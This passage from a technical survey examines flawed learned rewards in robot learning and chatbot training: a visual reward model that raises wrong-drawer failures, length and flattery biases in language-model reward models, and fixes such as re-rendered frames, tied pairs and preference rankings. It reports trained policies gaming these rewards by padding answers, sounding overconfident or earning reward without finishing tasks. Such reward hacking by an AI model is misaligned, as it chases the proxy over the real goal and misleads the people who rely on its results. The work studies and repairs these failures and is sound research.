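Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. After three more runs with each reward, the gap between Robometer and the control was 8.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 11.6. The real-robot figures are less precise because they come from 120 trials per row, but the 14.2-point gap is still clearly above zero.

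Results from a second starting policy show where the new failures came from. The researchers ran it from 512 starting conditions, trained it against Robometer five times, and ran each trained policy from the same conditions. Of the attempts that had originally achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-object failures. Training therefore mostly turned one kind of failure into a mix of successes and wrong-object failures.

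### Why accuracy and rising success gave no warning

Before training, a developer would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good.

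This figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Against attempts that achieved little, the AUROC was 0.914, and against wrong-object failures it was 0.539, barely better than chance. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, so they had little influence on the total:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the total would still have been 0.76.

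The success rate, which the developer would watch during training, went up. But it doesn't show how the failed attempts changed, or whether the robot also opened the upper drawer in successful ones. Across all attempts, including successes, the share in which the robot opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and by 5.0 points in the control.

### How optimization reweights outcomes

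A common way to keep a policy from changing too much is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures that change, and β sets its price. A small β means strong optimization. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one execution to another cannot improve the total. This requires r − β log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every execution, and solving for the new probability gives

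new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where r is the execution's reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Every execution therefore gains weight according to its reward, and an outcome's share grows if its executions gain more weight than the average. Under weak optimization, this happens exactly when the outcome's average reward is above the average for all executions. It doesn't matter that another outcome scores higher still.

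Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, handles the wrong object in 10 percent and achieves nothing in 70 percent, and the reward model scores these outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. The average score is 0.39. Success and handling the wrong object both score above that average, so training should make both more frequent.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
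| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 13% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% |

Wrong-object failures first become more common as attempts that achieve nothing become rarer, which raises the average score. Once the average passes 0.7, at a β of about 0.32, wrong-object failures score below average and begin to decline. Stronger optimization would eventually remove them, but only because success scores higher in this example.

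If the wrong object scores 0.95 instead of 0.7, the success rate still rises to 55 percent at β = 0.25, with wrong-object failures at 33 percent. At β = 0.02, success falls to 14 percent and wrong-object failures reach 86 percent. A developer watching the success rate would see only improvement at first, but would eventually notice the decline.

In the drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The formula therefore predicts that both outcomes would become more common, and they did.

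### Predictions and results

To compare the amounts, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts by exp(r/β), choosing β so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in actual training. The reweighting therefore predicted only how the reward gain would be divided among the outcomes. The table gives changes in percentage points. The *warm start* is the second starting policy, which had earlier trained on learned rewards. The success classifier is a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of image features into a probability of success. The researchers fitted it to outcomes recorded by the simulator.

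| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted / measured | Wrong object, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, Robometer | +9.7 / +10.0 | +7.2 / +10.2 |
| Demonstrations only, drawer opening | +14.3 / +14.5 | −2.5 / +1.9 |
| Warm start, Robometer | +4.1 / +8.4 | +3.9 / +3.8 |
| Warm start, success classifier | +33.3 / +15.9 | −5.8 / −1.1 |

The predicted direction is correct wherever the measured change is clearly different from zero, but some of the predicted amounts are far off. The formula can only redistribute behaviour that the policy already shows, whereas fine-tuning also creates new behaviour. The training algorithm also limited the size of each update and did not apply exactly the penalty in the formula.

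The formula fits better in a simpler version of the experiment, where the diffusion network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Two of the drawer runs showed the decline that strong optimization can cause. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

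A second task tested predictions made before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it would mostly have stacked the target otherwise. The relevant comparison was therefore between stacking the decoy and stacking the target, rather than between stacking the decoy and the average attempt.

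Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, stacking the target scored 0.73 from that position and 0.55 from the other, while stacking the decoy scored 0.67 and 0.52. Position affected the score more than whether the robot had stacked the right cube.

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
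|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the first arrangement, training on the true reward removed the wrong stacks, so Robometer caused the increase in wrong stacks. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent. The same reward model can therefore help or harm training on the same task, depending on how the cubes are arranged.

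The third arrangement also shows that applying the method takes judgement. Robometer scored the blue decoy very low wherever it lay. The researchers reasoned that the policy would make a single choice of position for both decoys, and that the low scores for blue would push this choice towards the target. If they had applied the formula to the near-red decoy separately, they would have wrongly predicted more stacks of that decoy. To use the formula correctly, researchers must know which behaviours the policy can trade off against each other, and this may be hard to establish for a less familiar task.

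### A learned cue or a plain mistake

Robometer's errors in the drawer task seem to come from crediting a movement that resembles the task. The researchers tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the recorded frames. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so Robometer did use the instruction to tell opening a drawer from lifting a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.747) than to those that had opened the top one (0.602), which were wrong-object failures under the original instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

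This fits the pattern of reward misidentification. In demonstrations, a robot normally opens the drawer named in the instruction, so a model can score the demonstrations well by recognizing the action and ignoring which drawer was named. Robometer's training includes videos paired with the instruction for another task, but the model could often reject those because the action or scene is different. The researchers recommend adding examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene.

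But they did not retrain Robometer on such examples, so the experiment doesn't show that its training data caused the error. Vision-language models are known to struggle with spatial words such as "middle", and Robometer may have inherited this weakness from the model it started from. It is even less clear that a learned cue caused the stacking errors, because nothing in the study explains why one position should score higher. A decoy of almost the same red is hard to distinguish, so those errors may be plain inaccuracy.

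The drawer result also only partly meets Tien and colleagues' definition, which requires a policy that does badly by the true reward. The drawer policy succeeded more often after training than before. Its success rate was a few points below the control's, but this gap was uncertain in the main comparison. The damage was in a kind of failure that the success rate does not distinguish from others. A robot that opens the wrong drawer may do more harm than one that stands still, even if both count as failures.

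### Changing the reward

Less training did not solve the problem. In the warm-start runs, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training and by 3.8 points at the end. Stopping early would have limited this increase but also given up most of the gain in success.

One repair changes the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator, rendered the eight frames again and scored the new frames. A robot that had wrongly opened the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes scored about the same as before. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as in the control.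 On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies.

In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased the errors, the repaired reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the correction came from the reset. The method needs no outcome labels or new reward model, but it does need a simulator and a list of the objects the task may move, which supplies the distinction Robometer failed to make.

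A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. The rule failed in the drawer task because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" would have made the problem worse, since the difference ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

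Training on the success classifier from the warm start raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable. But the classifier needed 384 labelled attempts at this one task, which is work that general reward models are meant to avoid.

Without repairing the reward, a developer can use the formula as a warning by running the starting policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with. In nine studies, this check correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward, and seven of those predictions came before training. But the studies covered only two tasks, and someone had to define the failure in advance.

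### Other policies trained on visual rewards

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, also used it to improve a general-purpose policy on a real robot. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt and reinforced the error. The policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

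Robometer may have done better there because the objects were easier to tell apart than two drawers of the same cabinet. The smaller stacking experiments in *CriticHack* fit this explanation. Training against Robometer increased wrong stacks in two of five runs with the near-red decoy, but in none of the five with the blue one.

A reward can also come before the task is complete. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked an unmodified vision-language model whether a robot had fitted a nut into place and used its answer as the reward. During training, the policy collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

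Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the vision-language model's instruction before policy training begins and leaves the model unchanged. It starts with a few demonstrations, three in simulation and ten on the real robot, and cuts each into clips that end at successive frames, most of them before the task is complete. A second model takes examples that the reward model misjudged and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new instruction if it improves the judgements, and weights false rewards a hundred times as heavily as missed successes.

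When the robot's task was to move a can, the new instruction reduced the share of unfinished clips that were falsely rewarded from 26.1 percent to zero, but the share of successes that were recognized also fell, from 100 to 68.8 percent. The gap between the average rewards for finished and unfinished clips therefore narrowed slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, yet policies trained on the new reward did better. The average reward for unfinished clips can be low even when a few situations, such as holding the can in the air, reliably earn a full reward, and a policy can learn to seek out those situations.

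On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-built success test and raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points over the original instruction. But the demonstrations show only correct attempts, so they provide no direct way to find an instruction that rejects the wrong object.

All of this is easier when the starting policy can already do part of the task. In the invented example above, suppose success begins at 0.1 percent instead of 20 percent, with the other 19.9 percentage points added to attempts that achieve nothing. At β = 0.25, success reaches only 1 percent, while wrong-object failures grow from 10 to 45 percent. The reward still scores success above wrong-object failures, but the starting policy succeeds too rarely to give training much success to reinforce.

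*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case, in which robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or true reward. The reward came from a video model that describes in words what has changed at each step and then estimates progress. Policies trained on this reward succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven tasks for rewards from GPT-5 and five for Gemini-3-Pro, both of which now have successors. Policies trained on rewards from Robometer, RoboReward or ReWiND almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks.

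Policies trained on GPT-5 or Gemini scores often earned high rewards without doing the task, for example because the model mistook an object hidden from view for one the robot had lifted. When SOLE-R1 failed, its scores usually stayed low, so the policy had too little guidance but was not steered towards a false success. This was partly because SOLE-R1's training data included genuine failures. When Schroeder and colleagues removed them and kept only demonstrations and partly reversed videos, policies exploited the reward much more often, for instance by hovering near the target object.

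*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) rewards the motion of objects instead of the appearance of the scene. Its model learns from videos of people how points on the relevant objects should move next. The robot gets a higher reward when the points move in the predicted direction, so a convincing pull beside a microwave's handle should earn little if the door stays still. Starting from ten robot demonstrations, the method raised success by over 30 percent with an hour of practice. Like the repair in the drawer experiment, it depends on a separate step that identifies the relevant objects, and an error in that step could still make it reward the motion of the wrong object.

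## Length and style in language-model reward models

A reward model for a chatbot takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Misleading cues are easier to measure in a chatbot's answers than in a robot's behaviour, because a short program can count many of them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts an answer's characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. The best-known cue is length. A chatbot's answer, unlike an episode in a control task, usually gets a single score at the end, so its length affects the score only if the reward model credits length.

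Developers usually fit the reward model to a fixed set of comparisons between answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. People may prefer the longer of two answers because it explains more, but the label records only which answer won. Suppose the longer answer wins 56 percent of comparisons and is typically 50 tokens longer, a token being a word or part of one. A reward model based only on length would then give the longer answer ln(56/44), or about 0.24, extra points. This preference is weak, but nothing in the data limits it. At the same rate, an answer 500 tokens longer earns 2.4 extra points, enough to make it the predicted winner 92 percent of the time. The spinning arm in Reacher gained reward through the same combination of a small slope and a large range.

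### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions. RLCD contains dialogues with synthetic preferences, made by prompting a model to write better and worse replies. They fitted a reward model to each dataset and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model's answers became longer in all three cases.

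To separate the effect of length from other improvements, one study sorted the answers from before and after training by length, into groups 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. If training only replaced short answers with long ones, the reward would rise overall but not within the groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
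| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average tokens, before / after training | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

On WebGPT, only 2 percent of the gain remained once length was held constant. The estimate is rough, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made the lengths overlap more, and the share of the gain that remained rose to 15 percent. This share was largest on Stack, at 53 percent, probably because answers there were already close to the length limit.

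Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often a simulated panel of judges, built on OpenAI models, preferred each method's answers to those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
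|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without the penalty for moving away | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced three-quarters of the improvement above 50 percent on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did worse than the length-trained policy's answers, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

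Balancing the data meant removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This helped only sometimes. On WebGPT, it eliminated the positive correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, however, a policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and in 57 percent of comparisons the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers.

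The reward models had learned little from most comparisons. Their strongest predictions followed length, even where length predicted the wrong answer. This may be why balancing the number of long and short winners was not enough.

### When length is part of quality

The gains from the length-only reward suggest that length can be a legitimate goal, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, because a longer answer may be more informative. A good reward should therefore correlate somewhat with length, and a correction that removes the whole correlation also removes some of the credit for content.

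Suppose the true reward is the number of correct facts in an answer. Each fact takes 20 words, and answers also contain varying amounts of padding, unrelated to the number of facts. The number of facts has a standard deviation of 2, and the padding has one of 30 words. The charge per word that brings the correlation with length to zero is

charge = covariance of reward and length / variance of length = 80 / 2,500 = 0.032

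A 20-word fact now raises the score by 0.36 points instead of 1, and a 40-word fact lowers it. Cutting 11 words of padding raises the score about as much as adding a 20-word fact, although padding has no effect on the true reward.

Controlled edits can distinguish the two roles of length. In an ordinary comparison, the better answer might have two more facts and 40 more words, so the label reflects only their combined value. Adding 40 words of padding to an answer shows how length affects the reward model's score, and replacing 40 words of padding with two facts shows how content affects it. The first edit should sometimes change the score, since readers may dislike padding or find a list easier to follow.

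### Edited answer pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used such edits to test for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original answer, reduces the effect of changes that any rewriting introduces. They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair.

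Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 13 percent, because both the models and people usually preferred them. A test that required models to be indifferent to lists would have treated this shared preference as a serious bias.

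The training data was probably part of the problem. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Across the five features in the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The models had apparently learned much stronger preferences from modest imbalances in the data.

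To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons, reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The original models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery somewhat weaker, so the training overcorrected. In every edited pair the feature appeared only in the losing answer, so a model could fit those pairs perfectly by always penalising the feature.

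Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that this is only a coarse check. A policy trained on the repaired rewards might still exploit the remaining errors.

Editing only one feature is also hard. Their example of a padded answer about exercise recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short version does not mention. It also says that people "may" benefit, where the short version says plainly that exercise improves health. A reward model that prefers the longer version could be responding to the extra detail.

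In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that asks a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and has it rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of them. These causal edits teach the reward model which qualities should change the score. To teach it to ignore style without editing style directly, Crome attaches existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. A long and a short answer about volcanoes are equally useless to someone who asked about taxes, so their difference in length should not affect the score.

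For a tie, the training loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins. The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers in pairs, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. RRM, an earlier method that also added training pairs, reached 82.5 percent. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety questions (87.1 percent against 74.7) and reasoning (94.4 against 87.3). With a standard Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, however, Crome scored 65.8 percent on the harder chat questions, below RRM's 69.2.

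The advantage also appeared when the reward models picked the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above an ordinary reward model's in 45 percent of cases and below it in 22 percent, with ties in the rest.

Crome remained sensitive to wording. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, when a second benchmark, reWordBench, altered inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. This may be because the tied pairs cover only irrelevant answers, so a reward model could learn to score those equally and still credit length in relevant ones. TRAIL has a similar loophole because its constraint covers only early frames.

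Srivastava and colleagues also tried tied pairs made up of an answer to the original question and its paraphrase. These target style more directly, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong. Adding any kind of tied pair they tested worked better than using causal edits alone. Pairs with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content worked best on reWordBench.

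### Penalties on length

A simpler correction subtracts points for length from a finished reward model's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, subtracting λ points per 100 tokens from the score of each answer. They ran four seeds at each of three values of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the answers, as intended, but also changed other behaviour.

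| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the length penalty, the chatbot became more confident and less factually accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, in which suppressing one cue shifts the optimization to another that correlates with it. A length penalty discourages hedges such as "I am not certain" because they take up words, and the answer then sounds more confident. The penalty may also have reduced factual accuracy by removing words the chatbot used to work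 towards an answer.

Corrections that aim for zero correlation between length and reward can also fail because they mix answers to different questions. Suppose that answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one question score 1 and 0, while answers of 500 and 600 tokens to another score 1.25 and 0.25. The correlation over all four answers is zero, yet the shorter answer to each question scores one point more. A policy chooses among answers to the same question, so it would learn to give shorter answers.

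Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they applied a published correction to five reward models. On a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual questions, however, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was larger than the original length bias. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

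A length correction can strengthen the bias it is meant to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied one to a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and measured the result on RewardBench 2, whose questions differed from those used to fit the correction. The rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The developers of several Skywork reward models had trained them to have no length bias. These models needed only small corrections, and one showed signs of already being overcorrected.

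### Telling expert text from model text

Adversarial imitation can also supply a reward for text, by training a discriminator to tell expert answers from the model's own instead of using labelled comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, warn that the discriminator may learn to detect who wrote an answer rather than how good it is. If the expert tends to use certain verbs or a particular format, an answer with those features can earn a high reward even when its content is poor.

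To remedy this, they first fine-tune a copy of the initial model on the expert answers, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. They then train the discriminator to separate the copy's answers from the initial model's. Both sets of answers come from closely related models, so accidental differences should be smaller. Comparing the copy directly with the expert would be worse because irrelevant differences may be the main ones left, as with the improving robot arms of Żołna and colleagues.

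In the tests, GPT-4 wrote the expert answers, and each reward was used to select the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. The reward based on the two related models did better than those that used expert text directly. On requests for help, GPT-4 rated the answers selected with it above ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model 93 percent of the time. But GPT-4 was judging imitations of its own writing, so it may have favoured the style. Fine-tuning copies the expert's habits along with the substance, and the discriminator can still use any habit the fine-tuned model has learned.

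The same researchers later reviewed the wider field in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) limit the discriminator's input to eight numbers per answer: ratings of the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, its mix of topics, and its length. The discriminator therefore cannot detect a favourite verb, and its weights show which features it credits. They trained one discriminator on answers for adults and another on answers for children, with GPT-5.1 as the expert.

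Both discriminators gave length a positive weight. When Wiliński and colleagues froze them and trained a fine-tuned model on the resulting reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens, already slightly longer than the expert's average of 532, to 1,480. If the other features stay fixed and their interactions with length are ignored, the published weights imply that this growth multiplies the odds of being classified as expert by about eleven for adults and eight for children. By the end, the discriminators ranked the model's answers above unseen expert answers about 92 percent of the time, a check that a developer could run without knowing the true reward.

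The table shows how often a separate language model preferred each trained policy to the original chatbot, excluding ties.

| Starting point and features | Frozen reward | Reward refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original chatbot, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original chatbot, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

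The fine-tuned model had scored 79.0 percent before this training, so training on the frozen reward that included length made it considerably worse. Refitting the discriminator on the policy's latest answers kept their length near 648 tokens, because an overlong answer no longer looked like the expert's. Removing length from the features worked about as well for the fine-tuned model and better for the original chatbot. Here a fuller answer could still get a higher helpfulness rating, so removing length did not remove all credit for completeness.

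The judge may have preferred long answers, but that would have favoured the 1,480-token policy, which did worst. The study used language models as experts and did not test whether refitting works as well with answers written by people, whose style differs more from the chatbot's.

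## Planted false cues and attempts to remove them

It is hard to say how much the reward for a chatbot's answer should depend on length, because a longer answer can be a better one. Researchers avoid this difficulty by planting a cue they know to be irrelevant. They can then separate the cue from the goal and see which one the learned reward tracks. The fixes tested this way, and a few related ones, all give the learner extra information, though the kind varies.

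### A glass of water in a gridworld

Chen and colleagues built six small tasks, called Confusing Minigrid, in which an agent moves around a grid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water is still only once the agent has succeeded, and it stays still from then on. A reward for still water therefore fits these recordings as well as a reward for reaching the goal, but an agent can earn the still-water reward by standing still anywhere.

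The three tasks differ in the obstacles between the agent and the goal. Empty has none, and Lava has a row of lava cells with a gap. In Dynamic Obstacles, blocks appear at random and can force the agent to stop in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues included this task because the water is still during these stops even though the agent has not succeeded, which might help the learner discover its mistake.

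In the other three tasks, the cue is a position or a colour, and it matches the goal in 90 percent of the training environments. The goal cell in Lava-Position is usually in the same place, the correct door in Go to Door is usually in the upper wall, and the key the agent must pick up in Fetch is usually yellow. In the test environments, the goal can be elsewhere and the key can have any colour.

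The recordings came from an almost random policy, an expert policy and one of intermediate skill. Chen and colleagues limited recordings with low returns to 10 percent of the data, since people avoid serious failures in practice. This limit makes the problem harder, because an agent that stops in the wrong place gets a low return, and those recordings show that the water can be still without the agent having succeeded.

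### Ranking the most informative executions

Their repair, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), asks people about the executions that would teach the learner most. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and draws ten of them at a time. For each execution, it estimates

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after a person has ranked it

where the uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution. Suppose that only two rewards remain, one for reaching the goal and one for still water, and that they are equally likely. Both put an execution that stops at the goal near the top of the ranking, so a person's answer reveals nothing and the gain is 0. An execution that stops in a corner belongs at the bottom according to one reward and at the top according to the other. The answer decides between them, and the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. IMPEC therefore asks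 about the corner.

The person places this execution in a single ranking of all those chosen so far. Each comparison with an execution in the middle of the remaining positions rules out about half of them, so placing one in a ranking of 30, the largest that Chen and colleagues allowed, takes about five comparisons. IMPEC often needs fewer, because it uses the partly trained reward to guess the position. Once the execution is placed, its order relative to all the others is known without further questions. A full ranking of 30 implies 435 comparisons if there are no ties. In Lava-Position, 600 questions produced 791 distinct comparisons with IMPEC and 594 with ordinary preference learning.

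If a person misplaces one execution in the ranking, the learner receives wrong comparisons between it and many others. Chen and colleagues list this sensitivity to noise as a limitation, and kept the noise in their experiments fairly low.

The table shows the average and standard deviation of the resulting policies' true return over five random seeds. The third method also chooses comparisons by information gain, but builds no ranking. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage for IMPEC at least this large if IMPEC were no better than ordinary preference learning.

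| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | Informative pairs, no ranking | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 0.26 |
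| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.37 |

The standard deviations in the water tasks are large because the methods learned the goal with some seeds and the cue with others. IMPEC's averages are higher mainly because it learned the cue less often. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Only Lava-Position gives a clear result, and the differences in Fetch and Go to Door could easily be due to chance. Every method did badly in Go to Door.

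In a further experiment with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed outright in two runs and ordinary preference learning in six. IMPEC without the ranking also failed in six, so choosing informative pairs was not enough by itself. With the ranking but a random choice of executions, it failed in four. The counts are too small to say which component matters more.

Ordinary preference learning also improved with more data, but slowly. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the spread between seeds fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues call this ten times the data IMPEC used, but they count only its 150 initial comparisons. People also answered another 150 questions during IMPEC's sorting, so the saving in human effort was fivefold. More comparisons could help because some recordings showed still water when the agent was not at the goal. IMPEC depends on those recordings too,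 since it only chooses from an existing collection.

### Reasons attached to preferences

When the data contains no exceptions to the correlation, people can still say why they preferred one execution. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, adds such a reason to each comparison. They tested it on the two cubes of different size and colour, where the added reason was "the cube is larger". A standard preference model for picking up the larger cube did little better than chance once the colours were swapped, even though the instruction already told the robot to handle the larger cube.

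A pretrained language model turns the instruction into a list of numbers, the vector θ, and the reason into another vector, ψ. A trainable network turns each execution into a vector φ of the same length. The reward is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

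The reward then splits into r_reason = φ_reason·θ and r_rest = φ_rest·θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model only to r_reason, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. Training also penalizes the squared difference between the two executions' values of r_rest.

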